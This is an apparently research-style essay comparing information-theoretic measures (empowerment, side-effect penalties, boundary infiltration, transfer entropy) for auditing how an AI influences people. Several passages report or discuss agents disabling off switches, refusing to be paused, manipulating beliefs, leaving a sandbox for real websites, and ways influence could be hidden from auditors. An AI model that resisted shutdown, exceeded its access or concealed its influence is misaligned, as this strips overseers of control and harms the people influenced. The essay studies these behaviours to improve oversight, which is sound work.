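If w counts houses without power, the switch now scores a million, and the desk lamp and the notebook both score zero. But this is no longer an information measure, because it has no logarithms or bits, and w alone determines which effects count. The vase objection also still applies. Breaking the vase removes the agent's ability to do harm equal to the vase's value, which lowers its penalty. The more valuable the vase, the larger the reduction, so the agent has an incentive to break it unless a separate penalty for actual damage is larger.

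The weights also require value judgments that measuring influence in bits seemed to avoid. For a power cut, counting houses is a reasonable start, but a hospital should count for more. For a vote, somebody has to decide which changes are harmful. If w assigns more harm to votes for one candidate than to votes for the other, the rule is partisan. If it assigns equal harm to every change, it needs a baseline vote, and it penalizes informing a voter as much as deceiving her.

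Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that ignoring the worth of outcomes can seriously mislead a designer even when the aim is to give people more power. They compared two policies for a robot assisting a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps to act. Under the first policy, the person can't reach any goal, but at each step can flip one of seven switches unrelated to the goals or do nothing. With these eight options per step, the person's empowerment is 3 log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Under the second policy, the switches are frozen but the person can always reach the goal. There are only 13 distinguishable histories, one for each combination of goal and arrival time plus one in which the person never moves, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant maximizing the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first policy, under which the person can't reach any goal.

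An alternative they examine scores a position by the probability that the person would attain each goal on a list if they pursued it. In simulations covering 50,000 randomly generated states, the rankings by empowerment and by goal attainment had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 means identical order. That figure overstates how well empowerment tracks goal attainment, because every outcome in the simulations was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. But attainment scores require someone to list the goals.

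With several people, the designer must also decide how to combine their power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes these choices explicit, using principles like those of welfare theory to combine power across people and over time. An earlier proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), warns that an AI pursuing such a total might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to be paused, or shift power from some people to others. It leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they raise total human power, but they would violate a rule meant to protect beliefs and shutdown decisions.

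### Why later side-effect penalties measure something else

The best-known later penalties compare the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, let R(x; s) be a score for how easily the agent can reach state s from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there and lower the longer the trip takes. Their relative reachability penalty averages the losses over all states:

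$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big),$$

where s_t is the current state and s'_t the baseline. Breaking a vase costs the agent something because every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable. Picking up a key costs nothing if the agent can still reach everything it could reach before. So relative reachability penalizes closing off options, while an empowerment penalty discourages having them.

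Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing a reduction in empowerment instead, but rejected it because empowerment doesn't depend on which states are reachable. If an agent makes one state unreachable and another reachable, its empowerment can stay the same. In their example, an agent that replaces a sushi dish on a conveyor belt with a vase could destroy the vase without penalty.

Attainable utility, a related penalty, uses a set of reward functions instead of states and averages the change in how well the agent could do on each. Its usual form counts gains as well as losses, so it can penalize acquiring a key. Counting gains brings it closer to limiting an agent's power, but the result depends on which reward functions the designer includes.

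In a small grid experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With doing nothing as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility when the penalty counted only losses, but left it alone when the penalty also counted gains.

Neither penalty measures influence on people well. If the time a reversal takes is ignored, relative reachability does not penalize a change the agent can reverse, so an assistant could change a voter's mind without penalty if it could later change it back. As *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* points out, both penalties concern what the agent can still do, not what people can do.

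### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Calculating empowerment exactly is feasible in a small maze but not for an agent that reads web pages and writes text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method that estimates empowerment from records of an agent's behavior. EELMA converts observations and actions into lists of numbers and trains neural networks to estimate how much an action helps predict a later observation.

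EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the agent's actual behavior rather than the maximum over all possible behavior. This brings back the constant-message problem. An agent that always takes the same action in a given situation has zero effective empowerment there, no matter how large the action's effects are.

The estimates were fairly accurate in two text games, a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, where the researchers could also calculate empowerment directly. Rank correlations between the estimated and calculated values were between 0.80 and 0.94. The researchers then tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four types of site, models with higher estimated empowerment also earned more task reward, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship,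 and the correlation across all sites was only 0.39.

If empowerment tracks competence, a general penalty on it partly penalizes doing the job well. The cases where empowerment doesn't track competence are also a problem for a penalty. On the Reddit-like site, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the simulation for real external websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment while it failed its tasks. An auditor might well want to know about that behavior. In a test of retail customer service, smaller models scored higher because they made many kinds of invalid tool calls and got many different error messages back, which is harmless noise.

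A more promising use is to flag moments when an agent gains access to something. The researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the estimates contain some error, and for usernames alone the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the method picked out the valid logins without anyone labeling logging in as important.

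Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. A monitor built on the measure might detect an AI logging in to the system that controls its shutdown, but could miss the AI talking an engineer out of using that system.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Empowerment can also measure how an AI affects people's own influence. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) cites earlier work in which agents that minimized a human's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while agents that maximized it were helpful. The earlier work left open how an assistant that empowers one person affects everyone else.

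Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this with three simulated agents on a five-by-five grid: a user, an assistant and a bystander. The user and the bystander walk toward goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes can block their way. The assistant learns to help the user and gets no reward for helping or harming the bystander. Disempowerment is the bystander's loss of effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps counting less, compared with the same setting under a reference assistant:

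$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A).$$

Here J_B is the bystander's total, π_A is the trained assistant's policy, and π_ref is the policy of the reference assistant, which acted at random in the experiments. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it.

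| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when maximizing user empowerment | Bystander disempowered when inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made little difference when the assistant could move only adjacent boxes, but a large difference when it could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander moved at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. In other layouts, an assistant stood on the bystander's goal, or left the bystander trapped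 in a corner because moving the box would not have helped the user.

These percentages depend heavily on the setup. The layout generator places boxes around the user's starting position, so the grids are more cramped than many shared spaces. The reference assistant acts at random instead of being absent, so it may itself help or hinder the bystander. The estimate also looks only three steps ahead and simulates all agents as moving at random, so it reflects the positions the trained assistant's policy leads to but not what the assistant would do next.

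Despite these limits, the measure can detect a loss that reachability would miss. If an assistant decides where a person ends up, she may still be able to reach every place she could before, but her own actions no longer determine which one she reaches. For the news assistant, this suggests asking how much a voter's choice still depends on her own reasoning, as well as how much it depends on the assistant.

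Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum weighted the two people equally, and the researchers note that there is no correct answer about whom to favor.

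## Measuring intrusion across a person's boundary

A chatbot and a device wired into a voter's brain could both change her vote, but only the chatbot has to go through her eyes and judgment. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, tried to capture this difference in terms of information flow in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect its surroundings. Critch instead started from the person and measured how much the outside world affects her without passing through her senses.

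### Dividing the world into four parts

Critch's definition is meant for any living system, from a single cell to a nation. It splits the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- The viscera, V, are the inside of the system. For a voter, they include her thoughts and intentions.
- The active boundary, A, is the part of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, such as her speech and movements.
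- The passive boundary, P, is the part that the environment mainly controls, such as the signals in her eyes and ears.
- The environment, E, is everything else, including any AI.

The four parts must cover the whole world without overlapping. The state of the world at each time step depends only on the state one step earlier, possibly with some randomness. To count as living, the system must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

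If the boundary is perfect, the environment can reach the viscera only through P, and the viscera can reach the environment only through A. The boundary is then a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the viscera and the environment independent of each other. Critch calls his version an approximate directed Markov blanket, approximate because real boundaries leak and directed because influence has separate channels inward and outward.

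The split between A and P is not always clear. In a comment on the post, Scott Garrabrant, who works on related mathematics, objected that both sides might control some parts of a boundary and neither might control others. Critch suggested assigning each feature by its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors. An AI that finishes a user's sentences as she types is a hard case, since the text is partly her action and partly something she perceives.

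### Infiltration and exfiltration

Infiltration measures leaks inward, and exfiltration measures leaks outward:

$$\text{Infil}(\phi)=\underset{t\ge 0}{\text{Agg}}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big),$$

$$\text{Exfil}(\phi)=\underset{t\ge 0}{\text{Agg}}\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big).$$

Here φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, and Agg combines the values for all time steps into one number. Infiltration is the information that the environment provides about a person's next thoughts and actions, given her current thoughts, actions and perceptions. It is a transfer entropy from the environment to the person, also conditioned on her perceptions.

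Critch allows Agg to be an average, an average that discounts later steps, or a maximum. The choice matters for rare intrusions. If an outside coin flip sets a person's intention on one step in a thousand, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits but the maximum is 1 bit. A rule meant to protect people from a single serious intrusion would need to use the maximum.

Exfiltration is closer to a measure of privacy. Suppose a headset reads a voter's intention from her brain waves and gets it right nine times in ten. If the rest of the world would otherwise have even odds of guessing her intention, the headset causes 0.53 bits of exfiltration. If she tells a pollster, she causes none, because the information leaves through her speech.

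### A voter with and without an implant

Suppose a voter reads one article at each time step, and each article favors either candidate 0 or candidate 1. Nine times in ten, her next intention matches the article. Otherwise, she chooses the other candidate on a whim. At each step, she also tells a pollster her intention from the previous step.

Her infiltration is zero. Someone who knows which article she read still can't predict her whims, but learning about the rest of the world wouldn't help. So a person can have zero infiltration and still be unpredictable and affected by her environment. The articles largely determine her intentions, but only through P.

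She now has an implant that reverses her new intention on half of all steps, chosen at random by a computer outside her. Her next intention is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip to someone who doesn't know what the computer chose, but someone who does know is uncertain only because of her one-in-ten whims. Infiltration is therefore about 0.53 bits per step.

If the implant reverses every intention, though, infiltration falls back to zero, as contamination did for the AI that reversed every vote. An analyst could avoid this by choosing a φ that includes histories in which the implant is off, but the definition doesn't require such a φ.

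### The rule that predicts a person

Critch connects infiltration to what he calls a decision rule, a function r that gives probabilities for a person's next viscera and actions based on her current viscera, actions and perceptions, but not on the environment. One way to score the rule is by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities.

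Critch notes that a rule can have zero error at every step only if infiltration is zero. With this way of scoring, a standard identity gives the exact relationship at each step:

$$\text{error of } r = I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big) + \text{mismatch of } r.$$

Infiltration is the error of the best rule that ignores the environment, measured as the average divergence between r and that rule. The table compares it with the error of the rule that described the voter before she had the implant. Under that earlier rule, she follows the article nine times in ten.

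| Share of intentions the implant reverses | Infiltration (bits per step) | Error of the old rule (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 2.28 |
| All | 0 | 2.54 |

The old rule's error keeps rising, while infiltration peaks at 50% and then falls. The error of a rule fitted beforehand is therefore the better measure for a prohibition on tampering with people. But this error also rises when a person changes for reasons of her own, such as growing up, so her change has to be compared with how she would have changed anyway.

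### Deception through the senses

A lie can influence a person through her senses, without an implant, and not register as infiltration. Suppose a chatbot gives a voter the wrong election date, and she plans to vote the day after the polls close. She read the message, so it belongs to P. The true date belongs to E, but once her perceptions are known, it doesn't help predict what she will do. Infiltration is therefore zero, as it would be if the same words had been true.

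Infiltration doesn't detect the manipulation because it measures only what the facts add once a person's perceptions are given, and a deceived person's perceptions don't match the facts. Exfiltration may not detect it either, because a chatbot that learns a user's fears from what she types has learned them through her active boundary.

Chris Lakin, who has written several posts developing Critch's idea, proposed a simpler rule in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), under which infiltration across a human's Markov blanket is a boundary violation. In a later post, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, he suggested that people whose mental boundaries are intact are not manipulated. The voter with the wrong date is a counterexample if infiltration is the measure. His claim could be true if an intact mental boundary also required her to filter out falsehoods,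 but then the definition would need an account of good filtering, which mutual information doesn't provide.

Widening the protected area doesn't solve the problem. If the analyst moves the boundary outward to include the voter's phone, the chatbot's messages still arrive through the passive boundary, which is now the phone's antenna. Moving the boundary inward can make the problem worse, because if the implant's electrode counts as part of P, its reversals become perceptions and infiltration is zero however often it fires.

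A commenter on Lakin's earlier post made the security version of this objection, arguing that a guarantee that attackers can use only the expected channels doesn't help much when those channels are enough for an attack. The commenter thought the only safe response to a superintelligent environment that doesn't filter its own messages might be to take no input from it for a very long time.

### Crossings that respect another's decisions

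Critch distinguished crossing a boundary from violating it. His example is two paramecia, single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey, which open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If Alex opens up in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Similarly, a patient who agrees to brain surgery has decided to allow a great deal of infiltration.

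This standard tests whether a crossing happens in accordance with the other party's decision rule. It partly covers manipulation. A decision rule has to keep describing the system over time, so the standard can detect the damage if a message persuades someone to take a drug that destroys her judgment. But it doesn't detect what the chatbot did by giving the voter the wrong date, because her rule responds to messages and she is still deciding by the same rule as before.

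One could add that people's rules include a refusal to be deceived. Critch points to the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a model of how a powerful institution should respect autonomy. It requires that subjects receive relevant information and understand it before they consent. That requirement would rule out the lie, but counting the bits that cross a boundary doesn't show whether the information is true or whether the person understood it.

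Critch wanted to avoid relying on people's preferences. He argued that boundaries are easier for different parties to agree on, because mutual information and causation mean the same to everyone. He also conjectured that respect for boundaries tends to emerge as a norm in colonies of living systems, but labeled this speculation. A comment under Lakin's later post gives a reason to doubt that preferences can be left out. Some viruses enter a cell because it lets them in, as it does nutrients, and the commenter could not distinguish the two cases without referring to what the cell wants.

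Another commenter there asked about seven borderline cases. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, answered using a stricter test than infiltration. He compares a model of people in which influence crosses the boundary only through the usual channels with the best model that allows influence to cross anywhere. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse, relative to the second's, than they would otherwise have been. If the first model describes people as they ordinarily are, this test catches the implant that reverses every intention.

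| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not |
| Destroying all her food sources | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure while she is dying | Definitely not |
| Enclosing her house in concrete while she is inside | Probably |
| Giving her food she would have bought anyway | Probably not |
| Offering a bad trade she will accept because of an ad she just saw | Definitely not |
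| Showing her that ad | Maybe |

Dalrymple concluded from the food case that an AI would also need a few positive goals, such as keeping people supplied with clean water. He called the ad a weak point of the concept. An unprecedented kind of stimulus would count as piercing the boundary, but an ad that works the way ads usually do would not. This leaves a large gap in the concept's coverage of political chatbots, which persuade people with ordinary text.

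Dalrymple offered two possible additions. The first would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, which would protect a user's political views but also rule out a news assistant. The second would add a separate criterion for deception, which would require modeling mental states as beliefs about the world. He said this model is certainly not fully accurate.

A further comment describes a hypothetical attacker who harms Steve by creating and then tormenting minds that Steve would care about, without ever telling him. Nothing inside Steve's boundary changes, so no measure of intrusion could detect the harm.

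### Boundaries that move

People move around, which is a problem for any boundary defined by a fixed set of variables. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, made this objection in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. If a model of the world has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of these regions.

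Lakin illustrates the difficulty with a grasshopper in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. The grasshopper may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. A blanket around both possible paths includes empty air, while a blanket around only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper leaves some of it out. Watching which way it hops doesn't help, because the model determines the blanket before anyone learns the values of its variables. A model with one variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is" would work, but its builder would first have to identify the grasshopper by some other means.

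John Wentworth replied that Demski's argument rules out only blankets made of nodes in a causal graph. A blanket can consist of any variables that make the inside and outside independent, including "the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is". Demski accepted that his argument had made an unnecessary assumption and marked the post as no longer endorsed. But he pointed out that if the variables don't correspond to nodes in a causal graph, it is unclear how to recover the distinction between inputs and outputs, which Critch's definition needs. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version lacks a way to represent where the agent is.

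Critch's own definition probably survives the objection, since his four parts are functions of the world's state and need not be fixed regions of space. The remaining difficulty is the practical one of writing down the function that picks out a person from a description of every particle.

Lakin proposed that an AI could find people's boundaries by causal discovery, which means using data or experiments to infer which variables affect which. He had the Causal Incentives group's methods in mind, and when he asked a member of the group whether this could work in the real world, the member answered roughly "possibly".

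Later work has made moving boundaries easier to handle. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes an algorithm that labels each observed point as part of an object, its blanket or the environment, and lets the labels change over time. A traveling wave can therefore have a blanket that travels with it. But the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data support best, as *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) points out in applying it to the design of a cup, where the blanket is the cup's surface. An AI told to respect every boundary it detected this way would have to respect the cup's surface too, unless someone also specified which boundaries matter.

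In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), Gunnar Zarncke tried to find agents in unlabeled data. His program groups variables that share a lot of mutual information, then tests whether each group has a blanket that leaks less than a chosen amount, ε. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer groups. He ran it on simulated agents that behaved like simple controllers.

The program tended to merge agents into one when they interacted or shared resources. It also treated identical solar panels as a single agent because they all responded to the sun in the same way. Such merging would be a serious failure in a system meant to protect users from an AI. A user who talked to her assistant all day might end up inside the same boundary as the assistant, and its influence on her would then no longer cross any boundary. Zarncke says the method can't yet discover agents in real-world data.

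### Conditioning on the whole world

Critch's four parts (V, A, P and E) describe the whole world rather than a simplified model of it, which in theory deals with shared causes. Anything that could affect both the environment and a person's next thoughts is already in one of the four parts, so positive infiltration means that something in the environment directly affected that person.

It doesn't mean that the AI was responsible, because E also contains viruses, drugs and other people. To single out the AI, an analyst could split the environment into the AI's state M and the rest, E′, and measure

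$$I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,M_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t,E'_t\big).$$

Infiltration at each step is the sum of this term and the information that E′ provides without M. The term still does not detect an AI that always intrudes in the same way.

No auditor can observe all these variables, and leaving some out can make infiltration appear where there is none. Suppose a voter's political leaning never changes, and a chatbot stores but never uses a guess about it that is right nine times in ten. An auditor who could see her leaning would find zero infiltration, because the guess adds no information about her next leaning beyond what her current one already gives. An auditor who sees only what she reads would find that the guess predicts her next leaning, and would report up to 0.53 bits. This is confounding, because her earlier leaning caused both the guess and her next leaning. Zarncke also warns about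 overlooked common causes, and notes that nobody can look inside people, though developers may have access to the internals of a powerful AI.

The length of a time step can also create false infiltration. This matters a lot for people, though Critch didn't consider the resolution of time crucial and left it for future work. Suppose an article favors one of two candidates at random, and a voter reads it and adopts its view. If the steps are short enough to separate reading from deciding, the article enters P first and V afterward, and infiltration is zero. If each step lasts a day, the article is in the environment at one midnight and has changed her intention by the next. Her perceptions at the first midnight contain no trace of it, so infiltration is 1 bit. An auditor who surveys users once a day would therefore count ordinary reading as an intrusion.

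## Transfer entropy between an AI's messages and people's behavior

Critch's infiltration requires a description of the whole world, but the auditor of a real system may have only logs of what the AI posted and what people did afterward. The auditor can estimate transfer entropy from those logs alone, but it can be positive when the AI has no effect on people and zero when the AI has a large effect.

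### What the measure was designed for

Schreiber proposed transfer entropy in 2000 to separate information that two systems exchange from information they share because of a common history or input. Time-delayed mutual information does not distinguish the two. In one of his tests, each of 100 simulated units in a row responded to its neighbor on one side. At a certain coupling strength, the units alternated regularly. The mutual information between neighbors was then 1 bit, but the transfer entropy was zero, because each unit's own past already predicted its next state.

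Econometrics had an older measure based on the same idea. Granger causality compares two regressions. One predicts the public's behavior from its own past, and the other also uses the AI's past messages. If e and e′ are the prediction errors of these two regressions, the measure is

$$F = \ln\frac{\operatorname{var}(e)}{\operatorname{var}(e')}.$$

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that F is twice the transfer entropy when all the variables are jointly Gaussian and both measures use natural logarithms. For example, if the AI's messages reduce the error variance by 20%, F is about 0.22 and the transfer entropy is about 0.11 nats, or 0.16 bits.

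The result lets an auditor with roughly Gaussian data use ordinary regression, which has well-understood significance tests. It also means transfer entropy shares the known weaknesses of Granger causality. Liang (2015), in *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio*, lists unobserved variables, records too coarse in time, and noisy observations as causes of spurious results. Barnett and colleagues note that identifying a system's physical causes unambiguously requires perturbing the system and observing the consequences.

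Correlation between the two series can also hide influence, which is the subject of *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026). Suppose a user's next opinion is a weighted sum of her current opinion, the AI's message and some Gaussian noise. Let s be the variance that the message contributes divided by the variance of the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the message and her current opinion. The transfer entropy from the AI to the user is

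$$T = \tfrac12\log_2\big(1+s(1-\rho^2)\big).$$

With s = 1, an AI whose messages are unrelated to her current opinion scores 0.5 bits, while one that closely mirrors her opinion (ρ = 0.9) scores only 0.13 bits, even though a given change in its message would move her just as far. Transfer entropy can therefore understate a flattering assistant's influence.

### A false alarm

Suppose the news at each step is a fair coin flip, C. The AI repeats it one step later with 90% accuracy. The public never reads the AI's posts, but reacts to the news two steps after it breaks, and the reaction matches the news 90% of the time.

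Each AI post and the public's behavior one step later both reflect the same item of news. They agree if both are accurate or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The public's own past doesn't help predict its next move, because each item of news is a fresh coin flip. The transfer entropy from the AI to the public is therefore

$$T_{AI\to public} = 1-H(0.18)\approx 0.32\text{ bits}.$$

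Transfer entropy from the public's behavior to the AI's messages is zero. An auditor with only the two logs would conclude that the public follows the AI, but if the operator switched the AI off, the public would behave exactly as before.

Schreiber suggested conditioning on a common driver when it is known. Here, the transfer entropy falls to zero if the auditor conditions on the news item that both the AI and the public are reacting to. Conditioning on the latest news instead leaves it at 0.32 bits, because the public hasn't reacted to that news yet. If the auditor's record of the right item is correct only nine times in ten, about 0.09 bits of false influence remain.

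### Influence that no single series carries

Transfer entropy can also miss influence entirely. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) gives an example in which two series of fair coin flips determine a third by exclusive or. For instance, an AI and a newspaper might each favor candidate 0 or candidate 1 at random every week, and a voter might lean toward candidate 1 the next week if they disagreed and toward candidate 0 if they agreed.

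The transfer entropy to the voter is zero from both the AI and the newspaper, because neither source alone helps predict what she will do. But changing the AI's message in any week would change her intention. An operator could use the same method to hide influence with two AI accounts. The first posts random bits, and the second chooses its posts so that the combination produces whatever intention the operator wants that week. If the intentions the operator wants are also evenly random, the transfer entropy measured from either account's log alone is zero.

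Their other example has only two series. Suppose the AI tells the voter each week, at random, either to keep her current intention or to switch, and she always obeys. The transfer entropy is now 1 bit. James and colleagues object that this bit comes from the message and her current intention together, since neither helps predict her next intention without the other. An analyst who considered the message first and her current intention second would attribute the whole bit to her current intention.

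Their objection relies on a strict definition of information flow, which counts only information whose cause lies solely in the source's past. The objection matters less for a rule against influence, since the AI does change the voter's mind whenever it tells her to switch. But it is a problem for an auditor who wants to divide responsibility between the AI and the voter. Crediting one bit to the AI and another to the voter's own past would add up to two bits, when her intention contains only one.

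### Conditioning on more series

Sun and Bollt proposed causation entropy, which conditions transfer entropy on the pasts of other series. For an AI X, a voter Y and a third series Z, it is

$$C_{X\to Y\mid(Y,Z)} = I(Y_t;X_{past}\mid Y_{past},Z_{past}).$$

Causation entropy is zero in the false alarm if Z is an accurate and complete record of the news. If Z is the newspaper, causation entropy detects the 1 bit of influence that transfer entropy missed. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) reports that, for Gaussian processes on tree-shaped networks, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning produces many false links, while causation entropy recovers the real ones.

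This remedy depends on the auditor having recorded every series that matters. Even then, conditioning on the wrong series can hide real influence. Suppose the AI picks a candidate by coin flip, persuades a voter's friend nine times in ten, and the friend then persuades the voter nine times in ten. With a long enough history, the transfer entropy from the AI to the voter is again 0.32 bits. Causation entropy is meant to exclude indirect effects, so conditioning on the friend's opinions reduces it to zero.

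The figures are the same as in the false alarm, but here the AI's influence is real. The auditor can tell the two cases apart by the order of events, since the news comes before the AI's post and the friend's change of mind comes after it. A rule that covers indirect influence should therefore condition on common causes that precede the AI's messages, but not on consequences of those messages. Daily logs may lose this order by putting all of these events in the same entry.

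Continuous data, such as reading time or a sentiment score, can make transfer entropy infinite. Bian and Bollt (2025) proved in *The problem of infinite information flow* that this happens when the source and the target's current state together completely determine the target's next state, but the current state alone leaves a continuous range of possible values. Transfer entropy is zero if the source has no effect on the next state. They propose dividing the values into small bins, which gives finite figures that can at least rank one system against another. Human behavior is noisy enough that the infinite case is unlikely to arise in this form, but the choice of bins would still affect whether an AI stayed below a limit set in bits.

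### Unique and synergistic information

Another remedy divides information by where it comes from. Partial information decomposition splits what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target Y into redundant information R, which either source provides, unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one provides, and synergistic information S, which requires both:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S.$$

Conditioning on X₂ removes the redundant part of X₁'s information but adds the synergistic part, so I(X₁; Y | X₂) = U₁ + S. If X₁ is the AI's past and X₂ is the voter's own past, this quantity is the transfer entropy. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) used the decomposition to distinguish kinds of transfer. James and colleagues suggested that only the unique part might count as information flow, but noted that no way of measuring it was broadly accepted.

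*Modes of Information Flow* (2018) offers a measure based on cryptography, which *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) explains in terms of a secret. Information flows from the AI's message to the voter's next intention only if the two could be used to form a secret that an eavesdropper who knows her current intention could not work out. The measure is intrinsic mutual information, a computable upper bound on the size of this secret. Subtracting it from transfer entropy gives the synergistic flow.

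When the voter obeys messages to keep or switch her intention, the intrinsic flow is zero and the synergistic flow is 1 bit. This resolves James and colleagues' objection about attribution, but an auditor who counted only intrinsic flow would clear an AI that can change her mind at will. Decomposing the information also doesn't remove a hidden common cause. In the false alarm, all 0.32 bits count as intrinsic flow because the public's past carries no information about the news that drives its next move.

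### Setting the messages instead of observing them

Ay and Polani dealt with common causes by replacing observation with intervention. Their information flow, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) presents it, is

$$I(X\to Y)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_y p(y\mid do(x))\log_2\frac{p(y\mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid do(x'))}.$$

Removing every "do" from the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With the interventions, the formula measures how well an observer could tell from Y which value an experimenter had set X to. In a conditional version, the experimenter also sets other variables. Lizier and Prokopenko explain that to isolate a direct effect, the experimenter must set enough of them to block every indirect path.

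The table compares the measures, in bits, on the four examples. The "other variable" is the news, the newspaper, the voter's current intention or the friend's opinion. Causation entropy conditions on that variable's past.

| Example | Transfer entropy | Causation entropy | Intrinsic flow | Ay and Polani's flow, setting only the AI's messages | The same, also setting the other variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
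| News drives both the AI and the public | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter compares the AI with a newspaper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI tells the voter to keep or switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI persuades a friend, who persuades the voter | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

The AI has no effect in the first example and has an effect in the other three, but no single column shows this pattern. An auditor who calculated both versions of Ay and Polani's flow would classify all four examples correctly, because the two are both zero only when the AI has no effect.

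James and colleagues conjectured that Ay and Polani's measure also confuses pairwise influence with joint influence. The two exclusive-or examples support this conjecture. The flow is zero if the experimenter sets only the messages and one bit if the experimenter sets both variables, and neither value separates the contributions of the two sources. For a prohibition, this fault is less serious than a false alarm, but it means that an auditor can't rely on one version of the measure.

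In *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a measure called causal strength for an arrow in a causal diagram. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) compares the arrow to a wire between two devices. The analyst cuts the wire and feeds the receiving end random values with the same distribution as the original signal. The causal strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's behavior before and after the cut.

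Cutting the wire from the AI to the voter gives a strength of 1 bit in both exclusive-or examples and zero in the false-alarm example, which has no such wire. When the AI works through a friend, the analyst has to cut the wire from the AI to the friend, which gives 0.53 bits. An AI that always sends the same message still gets a strength of zero, because the random replacement is drawn from the messages it sends, which are all identical.

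Causal information gain, which Simoes and colleagues introduced, is the average drop in uncertainty about Y when an experimenter sets X:

$$I_c = H(Y)-\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[H(Y\mid do(X=x))\big].$$

The experimenter chooses the distribution over settings used in the average. In the paper's model of an ice-cream shop, the number of people wearing shorts has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, and advertising has only 0.41. The causal information gain is zero for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising, which correctly indicates that advertising is the way to raise sales.

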